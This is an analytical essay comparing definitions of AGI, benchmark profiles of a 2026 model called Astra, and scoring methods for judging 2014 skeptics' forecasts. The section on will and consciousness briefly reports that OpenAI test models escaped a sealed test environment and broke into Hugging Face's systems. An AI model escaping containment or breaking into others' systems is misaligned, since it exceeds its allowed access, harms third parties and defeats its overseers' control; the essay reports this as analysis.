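In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's test with an employment test. He argued that machines with real human-level AI could do most of the tasks people do for pay, so the natural measure of progress is the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. OpenAI's charter has a similar test, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This test is stricter than Nilsson's because the systems must do the work better than people and with little supervision. It is also harder to apply, because someone has to decide which work is economically valuable. Johnson objected that the answer depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

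In *Do we already have AGI?*, written some months before Astra, Todd took the charter to mean that employers would rather hire the AI for almost any job, and he thought AI clearly fell short of that. Astra narrows the gap for office work, though a great deal of paid work is physical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software, but OpenAI reported no result for it on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks (EconoTimes, 2026).

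Investors don't seem to expect AI to meet the work definition soon. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add roughly a point to real interest rates, so an economy about to grow by 10% a year would have real rates near 10%. Rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, and Astra added little. This is evidence about what investors believe rather than what AI can do, though some investors should be betting on it if machines were about to outperform people at most valuable work.

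Under both versions of the work test, "decades" and "centuries" are still open.

OpenAI has also defined AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and journalists disagreed about which of its definitions Brockman had used. The Next Web thought he had used this one. Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had declared the charter's threshold crossed, a much stronger claim than Brockman's remarks support.

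### Levels of performance and breadth

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates a system on how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them, rather than setting a single threshold. As Todd explains it, a general system is a "competent AGI" when it matches the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert AGI" when it matches the 90th percentile. The tasks include metacognitive ones, such as planning and judging one's own work. The paper's 2025 update still placed the best models below "competent", at "emerging AGI".

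Whether AI counts as AGI therefore depends on the rung. On the lowest one, AI is already a kind of AGI, and both of the 2014 forecasts have failed. Aguilera Briones (2026) says in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the "competent" rung is closer to what most people had meant by AGI. Todd thought that AI failed to reach it because it was worse than almost everyone at projects lasting more than a couple of days, navigating simple websites, dealing with people who try to cheat it, and learning from long experience. Astra is much better at websites, but it is hard to argue that it learns from months on a job as a skilled employee does, so "competent" still looks out of reach. A generous grader could disagree, because the phrase "a wide range" is vague.

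### Human psychometrics

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to remove that vagueness. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrow ones such as induction and associative memory. They note that almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests have followed the theory since around 2000. The definition has ten broad components, each worth 10%, and a well-educated adult scores 100%.

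GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, mainly because its memory and perception were weak. Todd expected a later model with good supporting software to do better but doubted that it would reach 100% on every component. Nobody at OpenAI claimed such a score for Astra. So no published evidence shows that a model has met this definition, and both forecasts remain unresolved under it. Todd also guessed that an AI with a perfect score might still lack abilities that are hard to test, in which case the definition would be met before AGI existed.

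### Efficient learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns something new. He objects to measuring what a system can already do, because a machine can do well on a task if its makers trained it on millions of similar ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* accordingly defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

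Astra solved almost every level of ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the series, in fewer moves than a typical person, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI. The organisation had said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its reason is that the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and goals, while the definition covers any skill. No finite test can prove that Astra meets that definition, but finding one skill that it learns much more slowly than people do would prove that it doesn't.

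The verdict also depends on how the grader measures efficiency. Astra is efficient in moves, but it first trained on an enormous amount of data. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet. Ng made the same complaint about translation software in 2015. A grader who counts training data will say that AI still fails Chollet's definition by a wide margin, while one who counts only moves in a new game may think it is close to meeting it. Under either measure, the predictions of "decades" and "centuries" remain open.

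### A list of tasks

The last kind of definition is a list. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet in December 2024. In Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the two agreed on ten tasks, and agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI:

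- Four that an ordinary adult might manage: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
- Two at the level of an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Four at the limit of human ability: Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays, Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

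A panel of judges will decide whether each task was feasible by the end of 2027 with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Ten separate programs would not count, though some tailoring is allowed. Brundage will donate $20,000 if he loses, and Marcus will donate $2,000 if Brundage wins. On the money alone, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he is more than about 91% confident of winning.

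Marcus credited Astra with one or two of the ten tasks, according to 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*. That seems low. Astra's formal version of the Navier–Stokes proof is strong evidence for the last task, although the agreed test requires success on twenty out of twenty papers from different areas of mathematics. Discovering the proof could count as the Nobel-calibre task if the judges accept mathematics as science and OpenAI's staff contributed little. The case is weaker for prizewinning books and screenplays. Because AI must complete eight of the ten tasks to pass, the list's verdict for late 2026 is "not yet".

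| Definition | What it requires | Late 2026 | Forecasts of 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Passing for a person in typed conversation | Met, in its short form | "Decades" and "centuries" both failed |
| Nilsson, 2005, and OpenAI's charter | Doing, or outperforming people at, most paid work | Not met | Both open |
| DeepMind's levels, 2023: "emerging" | Broad ability at a low level | Met | Both failed |
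| DeepMind's levels, 2023: "competent" | Median skilled person, wide range of non-physical tasks | Probably not met | Both open |
| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | Eight of ten tasks | Not yet | Both open |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Matching a well-educated adult on ten abilities | Not shown | Both open |
| ARC Prize, after Chollet | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not shown | Both open |

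Where the verdict is still open, "decades" is much closer to coming true than "centuries". If AI takes another eight years to meet a definition, "decades" comes true under that definition, but AI would have to take another 88 years for "centuries" to come true.

Most of these definitions also did not exist when the skeptics made their predictions. Of those in the table, a skeptic in 2014 could have known only Turing's and Nilsson's, which now give opposite verdicts. Müller and Bostrom's "most human jobs" was also available, and it gives the same verdict as Nilsson's. A grader who wants a standard the speaker might have had in mind should probably start with the definitions based on work, because "human-level" in 2014 usually suggested more than good conversation, and Turing offered his test as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think.

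### Judging the definitions themselves

In a June 2026 paper, Aguilera Briones proposed a procedure for deciding whether a definition is fit to settle public disputes. It scores each definition on five criteria and audits who wrote the definition, who profits from its verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify that, and who may revise it. The procedure should also expose what the definition leaves unstated. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks", for example, doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much time and help they get.

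Aguilera Briones tried the procedure on the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels, psychometrics and learning did not. The claim could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and people who reject the idea of a threshold refused to answer. The claim sounds stronger than it is because "well-educated adult" is a demanding standard but "many tasks" is not. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with a well-educated adult, but they require it to match the adult on all ten abilities.

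The trial used sources from 2024 and 2025, before Astra, and Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone. The audit is the more useful half for grading the skeptics. Neither a company that sells AI nor a skeptic whose reputation depends on the answer should be the only judge of whether AGI has arrived.

Some people think no procedure will help. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud that was useful to point at from far away. She says AI is now inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others', and she would rather talk about specific milestones such as fully automated AI research. The newsletter AI Snake Oil argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone under any definition, because crossing a capability threshold would not by itself change much for businesses or policy. If they are right, neither "AGI is decades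 away" nor "AGI is near" was ever a well-formed forecast.

### Who has moved the threshold

Each side accuses the other of changing the test. Musser recounts that as machines learned to play chess and Go, and later to chat, the field kept changing the criteria so that only people met them. Many people now use "AGI" for something closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, objects that generality and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared that AGI was already here, arguing that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. This use of "AGI" fits the original contrast between "general" and "narrow" AI quite well, but it fits the phrase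 "human-level" badly.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of switching definitions, because he helped to develop the psychometric one and then answered Huang with the ten tasks. It adds that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. That criticism is fair, since very few people could write a Pulitzer-calibre book, and a reader made the same remark under the original bet. But Marcus had published the list twenty months before Astra came out, and nobody had shown that Astra met the psychometric definition either, so he gained nothing by switching.

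Forrester's own threshold is far lower. In August 2025 it described a first stage of AGI that it expected between 2026 and 2030. That stage requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain" under close supervision. People used to call a system confined to one domain narrow AI. The skeptics of 2014 were certainly wrong by that standard, but none of them predicted that such systems would not exist.

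The companies have also shifted their position. Huang first tied AGI to a billion-dollar company, and within six months he was applying no test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, shortly before the company's president announced the AGI era. A looser definition makes a product look historic and the skeptics look more foolish than they were, and a definition that keeps getting stricter protects a skeptic indefinitely. The best safeguard against both is to judge everybody by one definition that somebody wrote down before the system in question existed.

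### How much the choice of definition can change

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that definitions matter more as AGI gets nearer. If AI meets different definitions of AGI within a decade or two of each other, the choice of definition can determine whether a forecast of thirty years was right, but it cannot make a mistaken forecast of centuries right.

The choice of definition changes the verdict only if a forecast's deadline falls between the date AI meets the easiest definition and the date it meets the strictest. Suppose AI met the easiest in 2026 and will meet the strictest in 2046. A 2014 forecast that AGI was at least thirty years off has a deadline of 2044, so it fails on the easiest definition and succeeds on the strictest. A forecast made the same year of at least a century has a deadline of 2114 and fails on both.

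However, the 2044 deadline falls inside the spread only if the spread is more than eighteen years. If it is only ten years, AI meets the strictest definition in 2036, and the thirty-year forecast also fails under both definitions. The choice of definition then changes the verdict only on shorter forecasts, such as Etzioni's.

Irving's argument also explains why so few people worried about definitions in 2014. A spread of twenty years was a minor uncertainty for someone who expected AGI in a hundred years, but it is twice as long as the wait for someone who expects AGI in ten. Toner makes the same point with the cloud metaphor.

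The dates for different definitions can be much further apart than the assumed decade or two. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the even-odds date for machines doing every task was 2047, but Aguilera Briones notes that the date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. A 2014 forecast that AGI was at least a century away would be wrong if AGI arrived on the first date, but right by two years if it arrived on the second.

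A critic of the skeptics could reply that this gap deserves little weight, and would be mostly right. Both questions asked what machines could do, regardless of adoption, and an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. The respondents also answered before the advances of 2024 to 2026. Still, the survey shows that a spread of a decade or two is a guess about the future that someone could reasonably dispute.

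Irving's conclusion holds in a slightly weaker form. The existence of many definitions of AGI doesn't by itself defend a prediction of "centuries." A defender has to name a definition that AI will still not meet in 2114 and give a reason to expect that. The reason would have to be very strong to defend Aaronson's "many more centuries or millennia," while a modest disagreement about what human-level means could be enough to defend Cohn's "many decades" or Etzioni's twenty years.

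### Will, consciousness and physical skill

Defenders of the skeptics have proposed candidates for such a definition. They say the skeptics meant a machine with a will of its own, or a conscious one, or one with the physical skill of a person, and that Astra's test scores are therefore irrelevant.

The reply about will is strongest for Brooks, who wrote explicitly of volitional AI. It also has some support in the history of the term, since the definition that Toner quotes from Pennachin and Goertzel's 2007 book describes a program that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". But whether an AI has a will turned out to be a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Experts who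 discussed this and similar incidents saw no sign of machines developing a will of their own, according to Kagi News. One of them, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, worried instead that such systems find unexpected ways to pursue the goals people give them. A forecast that AI would have no will in 2026 may therefore be correct even though this kind of incident happened.

Skeptics have a weaker defence if they say that AGI requires consciousness. Gubrud excluded it from his definition in 1997, the expert surveys did not require it, and hardly any skeptics made dated forecasts about it. There is also no accepted test for consciousness in a machine, so a forecast about it could not be shown right or wrong, however much AI improved.

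Physical skill is easier to test. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to walk into a strange house and make a cup of coffee, and the AGI Society includes this test among the established proposals. Several newer definitions leave out physical skill. DeepMind's levels cover only non-physical tasks, and Marcus and Brundage dropped Marcus's earlier example of cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen because they didn't want their bet to depend on advances in hardware. Grading the skeptics by those definitions excludes the part of human ability where AI is weakest.

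Whether a skeptic can fairly cite the state of robotics depends on what the skeptic said. Nilsson's test and Müller and Bostrom's both cover ordinary jobs, including cooking and nursing, so a skeptic who meant human-level AI in that sense can fairly use this defence. Brooks can too, because he wrote about hands. The defence is weaker for Etzioni, because a program can take his fourth-grade science test without a body.

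## Adding up an uneven set of abilities

AI's abilities are uneven, and its clumsiness in a stranger's kitchen is only one example. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office automation. People can accurately quote the mathematics score to argue that the skeptics were wrong, or the office automation score to argue that they were right.

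The phrase "human-level AI" makes this problem easy to miss, because in people abilities tend to go together. Someone who can do research mathematics can nearly always update a customer record too. An AI may be able to do one but not the other, so a grader has to decide how to combine the scores for different abilities, and that decision can matter as much as the scores themselves.

### Ten scores and a total

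*A Definition of AGI* lists ten abilities, each worth 10 points. To score them, a grader gives the AI the kinds of tasks that psychologists give to people. The paper describes these tasks and gives examples but sets no fixed exam, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders can arrive at different totals.

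| Domain | Examples of what a grader asks for | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts about science, history and everyday life | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding typos, answering questions about a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed flights, working out an unstated sorting rule | 0 | 7 |
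| Working memory | Putting nonsense words in order, following a film | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recalling a conversation from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Solving a maze, seeing which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying text or reacting to a picture quickly | 3 | 3 |
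| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Nearly two thirds of the 30 points gained between GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing. Neither model scored anything for storing long-term memories. To score there, a model would have to remember the ending of a draft novel it read the day before, or a preference the user mentioned earlier that week. The paper compares the lack of this ability to amnesia, because the model has to learn the context again every time.

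A model can partly make up for such a weakness with a strength. It may not remember a company's code from one week to the next, but its working memory holds very long texts, so it can reread all the code at the start of each job. The paper calls these workarounds "capability contortions". It argues that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. OpenAI has since improved the workaround in Codex, its coding tool, where Astra can keep notes when its working memory fills up and search earlier parts of the job for details the notes left out.

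### How the averaging rule decides the verdict

The total of 57% is an arithmetic mean, so a strength in one domain can fully offset a weakness in another. The paper warns that a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory and still be badly impaired, and it recommends publishing all ten scores with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the arithmetic mean with a family of averages called generalised means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, the formula is:

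Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further. At p = 0 the formula is replaced by its limit, the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls toward negative infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

Suppose an AI scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 81%, and its generalized mean with p = 0.5 is about 73%. Its geometric mean is zero because the scores are multiplied together, and its minimum is also zero. If a grader sets the threshold for AGI at 80%, this AI passes by the arithmetic mean, but the geometric mean gives it the same score as an AI with no abilities.

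To avoid picking one exponent, Fourati averaged the results over every p from −1 to 1, which amounts to measuring the area under a curve. On this coherence-based measure, GPT-4 scores 7%, GPT-5 scores 24%, and the imaginary machine with one missing domain would score about 34%. For GPT-5, he started from an arithmetic mean of 58%, one percentage point above the published total.

A technical weakness of the measure is how it handles zeros. Fourati replaced each zero with one millionth of a full score so that a single zero would not wipe out the result. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although the true value is zero. With a floor of 1%, the published domain scores would give about 39%. When a model fails every memory question, no test can distinguish a true score of one millionth from one of one hundredth, so the choice of floor is close to arbitrary. That choice also affects the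 area.

The rule also changes how fast AI seems to improve. If GPT-5's memory score rose from zero to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise by three points, but its geometric mean would jump from zero to about 54%. A grader who uses the geometric mean will see almost no progress for years and then a sudden large increase.

Fourati defends the stricter averages by arguing that human abilities depend on one another and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. He also points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its score on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test on which versions of the model got between 10% and 18%. That agreement now looks like weak evidence, because Astra scores 95% on ARC-AGI-2 and this doesn't show that its abilities are 95% balanced.

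The weakest-link argument works better for a single job than for intelligence as a whole. A lack of long-term memory hardly matters for a proof that fits into one session, but it could ruin a year of managing a team. Suppose there are ten abilities, the AI has nine, and each job needs a random three. The AI can then do 70% of jobs. If each job needs six, it can do only 40%. Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI requires a machine to be able to do most human jobs, so this AI would meet it only in the first case. A skeptic's prediction about jobs should be scored in roughly this way, by counting the share of jobs for which the AI has every ability needed.

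### Profiles without a total

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) avoid a single total in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Their framework, published by Google DeepMind, also has ten parts, but the list is different and includes attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). It also counts motor movements as a kind of output, whereas *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out physical skill.

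The framework has three stages. First, evaluators give the AI a wide range of tasks it has not seen before, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the AI beats in each of the ten areas, and publish the resulting profile with its margins of error.

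This is still a plan, and the paper's profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, so nobody could yet draw a reliable profile of a real model.

Even without a total, a grader still needs a rule for judging the scores together. The paper suggests that a system below the human median in even one area would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, while one above it in all ten would probably do well in many. If a grader defined AGI as scoring above the median in all ten, most people would fail. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that a single general factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores. If ten abilities each correlated at 0.5 with the others, the factor would account for 55%, which is within that range. If the scores also followed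 bell curves, only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten.

Krakauer tested whether AI models have such a general factor. In tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, one factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to specialise in reasoning. If that is right, the choice of averaging rule mattered less in 2023, when models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. But the earlier group had only eight models and the later one four, and Krakauer calls the results provisional.

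### The profile of late 2026

AI is strongest in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). A month earlier an OpenAI system had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). A computer can check every step of both proofs. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so the Riemann proof is better evidence of what AI can do with an expert than of what it can do alone.

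Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, depended heavily on the test conditions. ARC Prize tested Astra in two set-ups. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 62.7%. In the other, the software also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long histories, and Astra scored 99.9%.

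The difference is largely one of memory. When ARC Prize told Astra to use little reasoning effort, it scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% in the more generous one, which suggests that Astra could work out the games but had trouble remembering what it had worked out. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage in the standard set-up. One could answer that human players also remember their reasoning between moves, so the more generous set-up is the fairer comparison.

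Both scores are far higher than those from the spring. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often noticed what a button did without working out what it was for, or mistook a game for an old one such as Breakout. Opus 4.7 once finished an opening level in 37 moves with a false theory of what clicking did, then applied the theory to the next level and got stuck.

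Performance on office work is less impressive, though it is improving quickly. A score of 41.4% was the highest yet on AutomationBench, a benchmark owned by the software company Zapier, according to eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*. No earlier model had passed 40%. The size of the improvement is unclear because Zapier gives OpenAI's previous model a score of 28.8%, while OpenAI gives it 18.1%.

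Reliability on longer tasks is another weak point. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures it with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is not how long a model can work unsupervised, though people often read it that way. If Hu's figures for Astra are time horizons in this sense, Astra's horizon is 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. On the kind of curve METR fits, the horizon at 90% would be only about 18 minutes.

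Those numbers are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has too few long tasks to estimate the horizon precisely. Tasks of similar length also differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

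METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared task lengths estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own research work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

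Programming at Google DeepMind shows the same mixture. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Some of that involvement may be due to company rules rather than the AI's limits.

Household robotics is harder to score. None of the scores above measures whether a robot could cook or clean in an unfamiliar home, and the AGI Society found that several abilities in proposed AGI tests had not been tested directly on Astra. AI100 includes embodied AI in its list of open grand challenges, which suggests that household robotics is still among the largest gaps.

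### The abilities that the skeptics called hard

The table compares this profile with the particular abilities that the skeptics thought machines would struggle with.

| Ability | Skeptic | Evidence in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a science test for fourth-graders | Etzioni | Astra scores 96% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions | Achieved |
| Combining narrow skills into something general | Allen and Greaves | One model does mathematics, coding, computer work and unfamiliar games | Largely achieved |
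| Understanding the things behind the labels | Brooks | Astra works out the rules of new games and plans with them | Achieved in small, closed worlds |
| Creativity | Ng | AI has found new proofs, but METR's staff found none of its test designs useful | Mixed |
| Learning from as little data as people do | Ng | Astra beats the typical player's move count on 96% of levels, after vast training | Disputed |
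| Doing what children find easy | Etzioni | Good conversation, weak long-term memory in 2025, poor physical skill | Partly achieved |
| Skill with the hands | Brooks | Embodied AI is still an open challenge | Not achieved |
| Having wants of its own | Brooks | No agreed test exists | Unknown |

The evidence on Brooks's complaint that deep learning labels things without understanding them has changed most within the year. The spring models failed at ARC-AGI-3 in almost that way, since they saw an object turn but did not realise that turning it would match the target. In September ARC Prize found that Astra wrote itself notes in a private shorthand, recording where the objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. Brooks could still reply that a game with fixed rules is much simpler than a house with people in it.

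Ng's comparison with human learners still depends on whether we count Astra's training data. A person also brings years of experience to a new game, but has read only a tiny fraction as much text as Astra.

Counting the rows in the table would not give a fair overall mark because, like the arithmetic mean, it weights every row equally. Passing a test for ten-year-olds would matter as much as being able to use one's hands.

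### A missing core or a shrinking remainder

Some people think the gaps show that current AI lacks something central to intelligence. On this view, memory, judgement and learning from experience are what make the other abilities useful, and the workarounds only hide their absence. METR's latest evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), supports this to some extent. It added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's earlier ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

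The way models are trained may explain the pattern. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes years to show, as with the choice of a research direction. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

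Others see the remaining gaps as shrinking. They can point to ARC-AGI-3, where the best score in the standard set-up rose from under 1% to 62.7% within months. METR's time horizons have also grown at a steady rate for years. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

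The length of tasks AI can complete may double steadily while its ability improves unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons was less impressive than it looks, but this doesn't apply to the later growth.

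AI may also be helping to close its own gaps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it. METR describes its uncertainty as significant, and outsiders can't check much of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

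The two sides disagree partly about whether a workaround counts. If a model keeps good notes and searches them well enough to run a project for a year, someone who cares about jobs will say that it has a memory, but someone who cares about how minds work may object that it is only looking things up. Burnell and colleagues take the practical side, since they test what a system can accomplish with its built-in tools, not how it does so. That seems right for grading most of the skeptics, who told the public what machines would not be able to do. It is less fair to Brooks, who also made claims about what was going on inside the machines.

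They also disagree about what a score near zero means. A test that every model fails can't distinguish a model that is nearly good enough from one that is hopeless, so METR's finding that none of the AI-designed tests was useful may not mean that AI is far from research judgement. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were also close to zero in the spring, and they were almost no help in predicting how soon a model would do well. More finely graded scores on open-ended work would help, because they should stay flat while the mathematics keeps improving if AI lacks some core ability, and should rise, even if slowly, if the set of things it can't do is shrinking.

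## Marking a forecast before its deadline

A grader can partly assess a 2014 forecast that AGI was two centuries away long before 2214. Each year without AGI counts slightly in the forecast's favour, and the arrival of AGI by 2026 would count heavily against it. To work out how heavily, the grader needs the probability that the forecaster gave to an early arrival. Brooks, Ng and the other skeptics never stated one, so the example below uses two imaginary forecasters who did.

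### Two forecasters after twelve years

In 2014 both forecasters assume that AGI has the same chance of arriving in any year that begins without it. One thinks there is an even chance of AGI within 200 years, the other within 35. The 35-year forecaster resembles a typical expert of the time, since the median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey expected even odds somewhere between 2040 and 2050. If a forecaster's median is M years, the chance of AGI within t years is:

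P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/M)

This comes to about 0.35% a year for the 200-year forecaster, or 4.1% over the twelve years to 2026, and 2.0% a year for the 35-year forecaster, or 21.2% over the same period.

If AGI counts as having arrived, the 35-year forecaster gave that outcome about 5.2 times as much probability as the 200-year forecaster did (21.2 ÷ 4.1). If it hasn't arrived, the 200-year forecaster did better, but only by about 1.2 to 1 (95.9 ÷ 78.8). Someone who found the two equally believable in 2014 should now be 84% confident in the 35-year forecaster if AGI is here, but only 55% confident in the 200-year forecaster if it isn't. AGI's arrival would be stronger evidence than its absence because both forecasters expected twelve years without it. The evidence would favour the 200-year forecaster by 5.2 to 1 only if AGI still hadn't arrived by about 2115.

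Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| | 200-year forecaster | 35-year forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2026 | 4.1% | 21.2% |
| Brier score if AGI has arrived | 0.920 | 0.622 |
| Brier score if it has not | 0.002 | 0.045 |

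If AGI has arrived, neither forecaster looks good. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

A grader who isn't sure whether AGI has arrived can still compare the two forecasters by their expected scores. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If AGI has arrived, the 35-year forecaster's log score is better by 1.65, the logarithm of 5.2. If it hasn't, that forecaster's score is worse by about 0.20, the logarithm of 1.2. A grader who gives arrival a probability of q therefore expects the 35-year forecaster to do better when 1.65q is greater than 0.20(1 − q), that is, when q is above about 11%. With the Brier score the threshold is about 13%, halfway between the two forecasts.

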